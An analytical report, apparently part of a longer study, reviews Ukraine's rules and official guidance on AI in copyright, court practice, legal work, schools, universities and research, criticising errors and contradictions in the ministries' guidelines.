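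Since 1 January 2023, Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law has given an unusual right, separate from ordinary copyright, in "non-original objects" that a computer program generates. The right applies only if the object differs from similar existing ones, the program made it without a person's direct participation, and the process respected other people's rights. It lasts 25 years from 1 January of the year after generation, so the right in a picture that a law firm generated in July 2025 would run until the end of 2050.

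The condition about other people's rights could undo much of this protection. The ministry treats training on copyrighted works as copying, which needs permission or a legal exception. On its reading, Ukraine's exception for text and data analysis allows permanent copies only for research, not commerce, while another exception covers only temporary copies. A law firm has no practical way to find out what an AI company copied, so it cannot be sure it has any right in its own picture.

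Ownership is also uncertain because the law lists who may hold the right, including the program's authors, licensees and lawful users, but sets no default among them. The lawyer therefore has to check the AI provider's terms of service. If somebody copies the picture, the owner can opt for compensation of twice the usual licence fee, or three times if the copying was deliberate.

### Case 925/200/22

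The best-known Ukrainian ruling on AI in court came before the guidelines, on 8 February 2024. After the Supreme Court's commercial division decided the dispute, the claimant's representative asked it to explain the term "voluntary obligation" in its judgment. The representative quoted ChatGPT's answers about the concept and argued that the court's use of the term contradicted its meaning in substantive law.

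The court refused to consider the application and found an abuse of procedural rights. *Огляд судової практики Верховного Суду щодо використання технології штучного інтелекту в судовому процесі* (2025), a digest on the judiciary's website, sets out the reasoning at length. The judges objected that the applicant was in effect asking them to confirm or refute the output of ChatGPT, which is not a recognised source of reliable, scientifically proven information. They found that by setting a chatbot's view against a final judgment, the applicant had questioned judicial discretion and disregarded the court's authority. They relied on an opinion by a Council of Europe advisory body of judges that technology may assist courts but only judges may decide. In their view, the applicant had used AI to contest a decision and not to help the administration of justice.

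One judge disagreed in a separate opinion, which the ministry summarises in the guidelines. The judge argued that referring to AI-generated information is not an abuse unless something else shows bad faith, and that this applicant had wanted to clarify the court's conclusions and had not shown disrespect.

The separate opinion is more convincing on the point about AI. Parties often question judicial reasoning, and a bad argument from a chatbot is no more insulting than the same argument from a textbook. But the majority had other grounds too. The procedural code gave no right to have this kind of judgment explained, and the application amounted to a second attempt to argue the case and raised questions that had never been in dispute. The court based its finding on all of this "in combination", so the ruling does not establish that quoting ChatGPT is always an abuse. The ministry is suitably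 cautious in the guidelines, warning only that a court *may* treat such a reference as disrespect.

### From opinions to invented citations

Courts have since given AI's opinions no weight, usually without calling their use an abuse. In case 925/496/24, decided in July 2025, the defendant wanted the court to examine answers from ChatGPT and Grok as electronic evidence of the literal meaning of a clause in a land lease. The Supreme Court held that AI can be a useful source of information but cannot replace judges or the rules of evidence. In September 2025 it gave no weight to the "impartial opinion" of an AI system that a party had cited in a request to remove the judges. It also refused to excuse a party who had missed an appeal deadline by about a year and whose explanation was that a paid version of an AI tool had become necessary only in April 2025.

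None of these litigants had deceived anyone. Citing invented rulings is more serious because it can mislead the court and waste its time. The Supreme Court's administrative division has held that citing non-existent Supreme Court rulings may indicate AI hallucinations and bad faith in the use of procedural rights, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary's notice *Submission of procedural documents citing non-existent Supreme Court resolutions and legal positions* (2026). It added that parties using AI must observe "the principle of professional human oversight".

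"Professional human oversight" is also the name of a principle in the lawyers' guidelines, while the media guidelines use only "human oversight". Bernaziuk, who helped write the guidelines, sits in the same division of the Supreme Court. The judges probably took the phrase from the lawyers' guidelines. If so, voluntary advice has become a duty that courts can enforce, without parliament passing a law. The duty applies to all parties, including people who have no lawyer and have never heard of the guidelines.

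The guidelines have not stopped false AI-generated citations from reaching the courts. At a conference in November 2026, the Supreme Court's president, Stanislav Kravchenko, described repeated cases of unchecked AI-generated claims and appeals that cited non-existent rulings or legislation, according to *У ВС нагадали, що судді не можуть перекласти на ШІ* (2026) in the legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Hloviuk's article *Апеляційна скарга з галюцинаціями штучного інтелекту* (2026) discusses one such filing in a criminal case. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens or how many of the filings come from lawyers, so it is impossible to tell whether the guidelines have reduced the number.

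The European Court of Human Rights has been tougher. In November 2026 it barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years, Закон і Бізнес reported in *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ* (2026). Her submission cited cases that did not exist and invented paragraphs in real judgments. She called these inaccuracies, but the court found the errors numerous, repeated and serious, and a quick search of its database would have exposed many of them. Ukrainian lawyers who bring cases to the court face the same risk.

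### Who has taken up the guidelines

The judiciary has done the most to write the narrower rules that the ministry hoped for. Bernaziuk's slides from October 2025 show that the draft AI rules for Supreme Court staff took account of the lawyers' guidelines and the ministry's advice to civil servants. The court adopted the rules on 8 December 2025. Staff may use AI to summarise case law, translate or check grammar, but they may not put restricted information into public AI tools, generate draft rulings automatically or try to predict how a particular judge will decide. The draft banned using AI on any case files, but the final version bans it only for files that contain personal data.

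The ban on prediction applies to court staff but not to lawyers. The ministry's guidelines list forecasting court decisions as a legitimate use of AI and recommend products that do it.

Judges have also studied the guidelines. In October 2025 the National School of Judges ran a training session on them, *Принципи відповідального використання ШІ за рекомендаціями Мінцифри* (2025). The speaker was Bernaziuk, who had also spoken at the guidelines' presentation with the Ukrainian Bar Association in September 2025. Much of the visible uptake in the courts is thus due to one energetic judge, which is an encouraging sign of the value of involving practitioners but weaker evidence about the profession as a whole.

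The bar's response is less clear. The Ukrainian National Bar Association, the self-governing body for advocates, hosts the ministry's slides on the guidelines on its website, but this does not amount to adopting rules. The slides' section on the guidelines' purpose still contains a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

### Borrowed and outdated passages

The guidelines needed more review by human professionals. The main text ends with a 14-item checklist, and one item tells lawyers to meet their professional obligations under the "SRA Code of Conduct" without explaining the initials. The SRA is the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales and has no power over lawyers in Ukraine.

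Nearly the whole list appears to be a translation of the checklist in *Generative AI: the essentials*, the Law Society of England and Wales's guidance for solicitors. Another sign of this is that the English advice to document inputs, outputs and any errors became "enter, output documents and any errors" in the Ukrainian version, as if "document" were a noun. Most of the advice is sensible in any country, but the list refers to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) instead of the Ukrainian ethics rules that an advocate has to follow.

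Other passages contradict each other. The ministry reports that the US Federal Trade Commission fined DoNotPay, a self-described "robot lawyer", $193,000 for false advertising, and then twice lists DoNotPay among useful tools. It recommends the Ukrainian service WINCOURT for predicting rulings, but mentions only the second time it lists the service that nobody has updated its database since the start of the war. It also repeats the Supreme Court's statement from February 2024 that Ukraine has no clear ethical standards for AI in court proceedings. This was no longer true in July 2025, and the ministry had explained Article 16 twenty pages earlier.

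Three of the document's web links carry a tag indicating that someone reached those pages through ChatGPT. That is a good way to find sources, but the ministry asks lawyers to be open about their use of AI and doesn't disclose its own in the document.

The advice on data settings went out of date fastest. The ministry contrasted ChatGPT, where users have to switch off training themselves, with Anthropic's Claude, which as of July 2025 did not train on most conversations by default. On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless users opted out, and keep those chats for up to five years. The change did not affect business plans. A lawyer who relied on the guidelines that autumn could have left training on in a personal Claude account, because the ministry had described it as off by default.

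The ministry's advice to turn off training in ChatGPT remained sound. It also recommended temporary chats, which it said disappear after 30 days, but their deletion was already unreliable when the guidelines were published. From May to September 2025, a US court order in a copyright case brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order also covered the Team plan, which the ministry recommends among the safer business options.

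The ministry warned readers to check whether its information was current, and it dated its description of Claude. It would have done better to explain which settings to look for and leave out what they were in July 2025. The presumption of openness does not go out of date, and a lawyer who followed it would not have exposed any client's secrets because of either error.

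## Guidelines for schools, universities and researchers

In education, the ministry had to address which work people should still do themselves, a question that hardly comes up in its advice to journalists and lawyers. While a client rarely minds if a chatbot wrote the first draft of a contract, as long as the lawyer has checked it, a university cares who wrote an essay because the student is supposed to learn from writing it.

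### The school draft

Fedorov announced draft guidelines for school teachers in the week of 20 May 2024. He described them as his ministry's work with help from the Ministry of Education and Science, according to the news agency UNN's *The Ministry of Education has developed guidelines on artificial intelligence for schools*, though its headline names only the other ministry. A digest for teachers from the same week names both ministries as authors, which is probably the fairest description. Practising teachers also contributed, including Oksana Pasichnyk, a computer science teacher in Lviv who sat on the working group and presented the guidelines to Israeli readers in *Ukraine’s AI in Secondary Education Guidelines* (2025).

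The 62-page draft contains advice on writing prompts, lists of tools and ideas for using them in lessons, with particular emphasis on safety. In the introduction, the ministries present it as part of the Roadmap. They also note that the EU AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, such as automated decisions on whether an applicant meets the entry requirements. Few teachers make decisions of that kind, and using a chatbot to write quiz questions is not on the Act's high-risk list.

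The ministries asked for comments, and the published ones were mild. On 4 June 2024 Dmytro Lubinets, the Ombudsman, agreed that AI could revolutionise Ukrainian education but warned that it can lead to the misuse of confidential information, especially about children. The ministries do not seem to have replied publicly.

They had promised a final version for the start of the school year in September 2024, and one appears to exist, though perhaps a year late. In October 2025 the Odesa region's education department posted a letter from the education ministry to regional education chiefs with the recommendations attached, and in it the ministry no longer calls them a draft. This route may matter more than the wording, because head teachers who receive advice through the same channel as their instructions will probably treat it as an instruction, whatever its legal status.

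### Calculators and the case against a ban

The two ministries published guidelines for universities, *Рекомендації щодо відповідального впровадження та використання технологій штучного інтелекту в закладах вищої освіти*, in April 2025. A working group of 15 people helped write them, and the British government again paid for the work.

The ministry opposes banning generative AI, which it considers short-sighted and harmful, like banning calculators or computers in their day. It accepts that the technology hallucinates, but says universities should teach people to recognise and reduce hallucinations, which it considers the most important skill in working with generative AI at present. It also expects AI to reduce entry-level jobs, so students would have to get their first work experience at university, through projects and simulations of real working conditions.

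The ministry's comparison of AI with calculators is a good argument against banning AI throughout a university, but not against banning it in a particular assignment. Plenty of mathematics exams reasonably forbid calculators because they test whether pupils can do the arithmetic. A chatbot can also write a whole essay, while a calculator leaves most of the problem to the pupil. The ministry accepts such bans in practice, since the first option in its sample policy is a ban on generative AI in assessed work.

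### Seven principles from Brussels

The guidelines take their seven ethical principles from a 2019 document by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The principles are human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, the wellbeing of society and the environment, and accountability. They are older than the EU AI Act and have no legal force of their own.

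The ministry adds examples from university life. If software marks students' work, teachers should be able to review and approve the results. Students should understand how a personalised learning system reaches its decisions, and universities should regularly audit any AI that affects academic decisions. Much of this is realistic only for systems that a university buys or builds, because a lecturer cannot audit an outside service such as ChatGPT.

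The ministry's example of privacy contradicts its later legal advice. In the example, platforms for analysing students' learning should use only data that the students have agreed to share. Fourteen pages later, the ministry correctly explains that consent is often the wrong legal basis and that a university should consider the other five first. Students can hardly refuse freely when the university asking for their consent also grades them.

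The ministry also warns that EU law classes university AI systems as high-risk if they decide on admission, assess learning or monitor tests for cheating. Elsewhere it lists automated marking among the ordinary uses of AI. A university that adopts automated marking now will have to meet much heavier requirements once Ukraine brings in the EU rules.

### Every university writes its own rules

The ministry wants each university to adopt a policy on AI use. It saw no point in an exhaustive list of permitted and forbidden tasks, because generative AI is a universal tool. The university's governing body sets the general rules, faculties and departments can add their own, and lecturers explain in the course programme what students may do with AI. The policy should define who it applies to, when people must disclose their use of AI and what happens if they break the rules. The university should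 publish it and keep it up to date.

This division of labour is sensible, because a ban that suits a translation exam would make little sense in a programming course. It also makes the guidelines less voluntary for students than they appear, because a university that adopts the advice as its own policy can punish students who ignore it.

The sample policy lets each department or degree programme choose its position from two lists. Under the shorter list, a department can ban generative AI in assessed work (with an optional exception for spelling and grammar checkers), allow it for certain parts of an assignment, or allow it freely. Students must disclose their use under the last two options.

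The longer menu is a five-level scale, which the ministry took from a published study of the Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale. Suppose a second-year economics student has to write an essay at home on how the war has changed Ukraine's grain exports. The lecturer could set any of these levels:

| Level | Rule | What the student may do |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The student may not use AI at any stage. | Find the figures, plan the essay and write it alone |
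| AI help with ideas and structure | AI may suggest ideas, an outline and improvements, but the final text may not contain anything it wrote. | Ask a chatbot which causes to consider, then write every sentence |
| AI editing | AI may improve the student's text but not add content. The student attaches the original. | Have a chatbot polish the finished draft and hand in both versions |
| AI completes tasks, a human evaluates | AI does certain parts. The student cites and critically discusses its output. | Have a chatbot describe the new export routes, then check its account against trade statistics |
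| Full AI | AI works as a "co-pilot" throughout, and the student need not specify which content it created. | Write the whole essay with a chatbot |

The fourth level is the most useful for teaching the skill the ministry values most. If the chatbot invents a tonnage, the student earns marks by catching it. The lower levels give honest students clear instructions, but a lecturer has little hope of enforcing them for work done at home. Nobody can tell from an essay whether a chatbot suggested the outline, and a student could ask the chatbot to write a clumsy "original" for the appendix.

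The ministry's best suggestion is to add an oral presentation or interview where students have to explain their essays. This works, but interviewing 60 students for ten minutes each takes ten hours.

The top level, "Full AI", also conflicts with the guidelines' chapter on academic integrity. That chapter says students must always disclose that they used AI, show the prompt, and identify which parts they took unchanged and which they revised. At the "Full AI" level, they don't have to identify AI content at all. A university that copied both passages into its policy would give its students contradictory instructions.

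### Academic integrity

The ministry lists as a "myth" the idea that using AI leads to academic dishonesty. It argues that students and staff can avoid violations if they use AI properly and acknowledge it. Students may use it to find articles, get explanations of difficult concepts, generate ideas for an essay or practise for exams. Lecturers may use it to write tests and help assess the structure and style of students' work.

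The ministry divides the use of AI into four stages to find where things go wrong. First, the user chooses a purpose, which may already be dishonest, such as mass-producing papers for a degree or a grant. The user then writes the prompt, possibly wording it to get the desired answer instead of an accurate one. Next, the system generates a result, which may contain plagiarism or made-up data. Finally, the user does something with the result, such as secretly bringing it into an exam.

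In the third stage, the ministry distinguishes accidental violations, which come from the technology's flaws, from deliberate ones. But it also writes that the "dishonesty of AI" is a consequence of the dishonesty of the person who wants to reuse the output. That is too harsh on a first-year student who carelessly trusts an invented reference. The ministry says in the introduction that a university's policy should describe what to do about unintentional violations, but the sample policy contains no such procedure.

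An acknowledgement should give the purpose of using AI, the task, the exact prompt, the tool and what the student did with the answer. The ministry adds that lecturers should not hold an honest acknowledgement against the student. This matters because students who expect suspicion will keep quiet about using AI.

Some of the ministry's advice on designing assignments is out of date. Oral exams and data that students collect themselves still make cheating harder, but the fictional case studies and non-text material it also recommends do very little to keep AI out. Its own annex already showed in April 2025 that AI could read images, with an example of AI translating a photograph of a newspaper from 1912.

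Binding rules on academic integrity come from the law on education. Article 42, as parliament passed it in 2017, lists violations such as plagiarism, fabrication, falsification and cheating, with penalties for students ranging from retaking a test to expulsion. The article did not mention AI, but it defined cheating as doing written work with external sources other than the permitted ones, which describes chatbot use reasonably well. Whether a student who uses a chatbot has cheated therefore depends on what the university or lecturer has permitted, so the level they choose on the scale can have legal consequences.

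### Errors in the ministry's examples

The newspaper in the annex is about the *Titanic*. According to the AI translation, 132 first-class passengers had been accounted for: 89 women, 63 men and six children. Those three groups add up to 158. The AI may have misread the photograph, or the newspaper may have printed the wrong figures in 1912, but the ministry presents the translation as a success and does not mention the discrepancy.

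Another example is code from ChatGPT that draws a water molecule. The ministry praises code for its precision and tells readers they can paste this example into an editor without changes. The drawing labels the angle between the two hydrogen–oxygen bonds as 104.5°, the correct value for water, but the coordinates in the code produce an angle of about 127°.

The chapter on foreign experience is also shaky. The ministry cites a 2024 McKinsey study for the claim that 60% of educational institutions worldwide already use AI. The link leads to an article whose title is about using machine learning to improve student success, and its URL contains a ChatGPT tag. The figure may still be right, but the ministry should have checked it before publication, especially since it presents spotting hallucinations as the most important skill.

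### Rules for researchers

The university guidelines already covered research, mostly by estimating the risk to academic integrity in nine kinds of work. The ministry considered the risk fairly low when AI searches and summarises literature, looks for similar patents or translates articles. It saw possible authorship problems when AI helps to generate ideas or assess whether a result is new. The ministry underestimated the risk in literature searches, because invented references can end up in a scientific article as easily as in a court filing.

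On 22 October 2026 the ministry published separate guidelines for researchers, which it drew up with a group of experts. They also address reviewers, journal editors and research institutions. The ministry's announcement, *Штучний інтелект ніколи не стане співавтором*, sets out the main rules:

- Researchers may not name an AI system as an author or use one to fabricate information.
- They must keep human control over the work and disclose their use of AI under a taxonomy called GAIDeT.
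- Reviewers must keep manuscripts confidential and may not delegate the expert assessment to AI.
- Nobody may involve AI in decisions on researchers' qualifications or funding.
- An editor may not reject a paper solely because of the score from an AI-text detector.

The ministry considers it safe to use AI for spelling, basic formatting, keywords, program code, and editing or translating text the author has already written. AI may also help structure the researcher's own ideas. The announcement does not explain what a researcher should do when the main idea came from the AI. In 2025 the ministry said students could use AI to generate new hypotheses without violating academic integrity.

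GAIDeT stands for Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, and most of the researchers who devised it are Ukrainian. Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (Національний репозитарій академічних текстів) compares it to CRediT, a standard list of roles that journals use to show what each human author contributed. GAIDeT divides research into defined tasks, such as searching the literature, cleaning data or translating, and authors select the ones they delegated to AI.

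A biologist might write an article in Ukrainian, then use a chatbot to translate it into English and write code for a graph. The declaration would list the translation and the code, give the tool's full name and version, and name the author who supervised its use. Editors would then know which parts to check more closely. They would not learn how good the translation is, and they would have to trust that the biologist's list is complete.

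*Інструкція щодо використання GAIDeT Declaration Generator в освітньому процесі* calls for students to include the same declaration in every written, qualification or project work that involved generative AI, which is stricter than the top level of the ministry's scale for students. It recommends a free online form that produces the text.

### Why a detector score is not enough

AI-text detectors use patterns in wording to estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They can miss generated text and flag human writing. The ministry also allows Ukrainian researchers to translate their own articles with AI, so a detector could correctly flag the sentences in a researcher's English article as machine-generated even though the researcher broke no rule.

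The ministry has become more cautious about detectors since the university guidelines, which recommended the British experience with Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that also looks for AI text, and did not mention false accusations. Students still have no equivalent of the researchers' rule. The closest is a line in the sample policy advising departments that suspect AI use to test the student's knowledge by other means, which is fairer than relying on a detector's percentage.

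### "Forbidden" in an advisory document

The ministry calls the researchers' guidelines "recommendations", but its announcement phrases many of them as commands. Researchers are "categorically forbidden" to list AI as an author, and specialists are "obliged" to disclose their use of it. The press repeated much of this language. Закон і Бізнес wrote that the ministry recommends that reviewers not delegate their assessments, but listed the rules for researchers under the heading "What is forbidden". Урядовий кур’єр, the government's newspaper, wrote that the document "requires" transparency.

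The guidelines are not binding, but Ukrainian law forbids some of these practices. Fabricating data violates the education law. Copyright law recognises only a natural person as an author, so AI cannot be one. If software alone refused someone a grant, the data protection law's rules on automated decisions could apply. The ministry's rule covers any involvement of AI in the decision, and the part that goes beyond the law is only advice. The rules on GAIDeT and detectors are also only advice, unless an institution or journal adopts them.

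Journals have more power here than the ministry because they can refuse to publish. In October 2026, four international scholarly publishing organisations released a new version of their shared principles, which the national repository summarised in *Як наукові журнали відповідають на виклики штучного інтелекту та шахрайства*. Under the new version, journals must set rules for authors' use of AI, AI cannot be an author, and reviewers must declare whether they used it. The Ukrainian advice on peer review seems stricter but is compatible with these principles, since a reviewer could use AI to polish the wording of a report, declare this and still do the assessment personally.

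The commanding tone probably makes busy researchers more likely to comply. It also makes it harder for them to tell which rules they could lose a degree for breaking and which are optional. The ministry could have explained the difference in a sentence or two.

### What institutions have adopted

Ukrainian universities and research institutes are writing their own AI rules. Poltava State Agrarian University approved its rules on 26 May 2026, and the rector put them into effect the same day. Two days later, the academic council of the National Academy of Sciences' institute for mathematical machines and systems approved a regulation on AI in research, teaching and management. Rivne State University of Humanities has a 2026 policy that also covers creative work and publishing. The State University of Information and Communication Technologies in Kyiv has posted the ministry's guidelines on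 its website.

The ministry asked for documents like these, but it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. Universities had other reasons to act, because their students were already using chatbots and journals were asking their researchers about AI. The Poltava rules, the Academy of Sciences rules and a new academic integrity regulation at the armed forces' central research institute all appeared within days of each other, more than a year after the ministry's advice. A shared cause in spring 2026, perhaps a change in the law or just the last meetings before the summer, would explain this timing better than the guidelines do.

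There also seem to be no surveys comparing how Ukrainian students, teachers or researchers used AI before and after the guidelines. Such a comparison would be too early for researchers anyway, because their guidelines were six weeks old at the start of December 2026.
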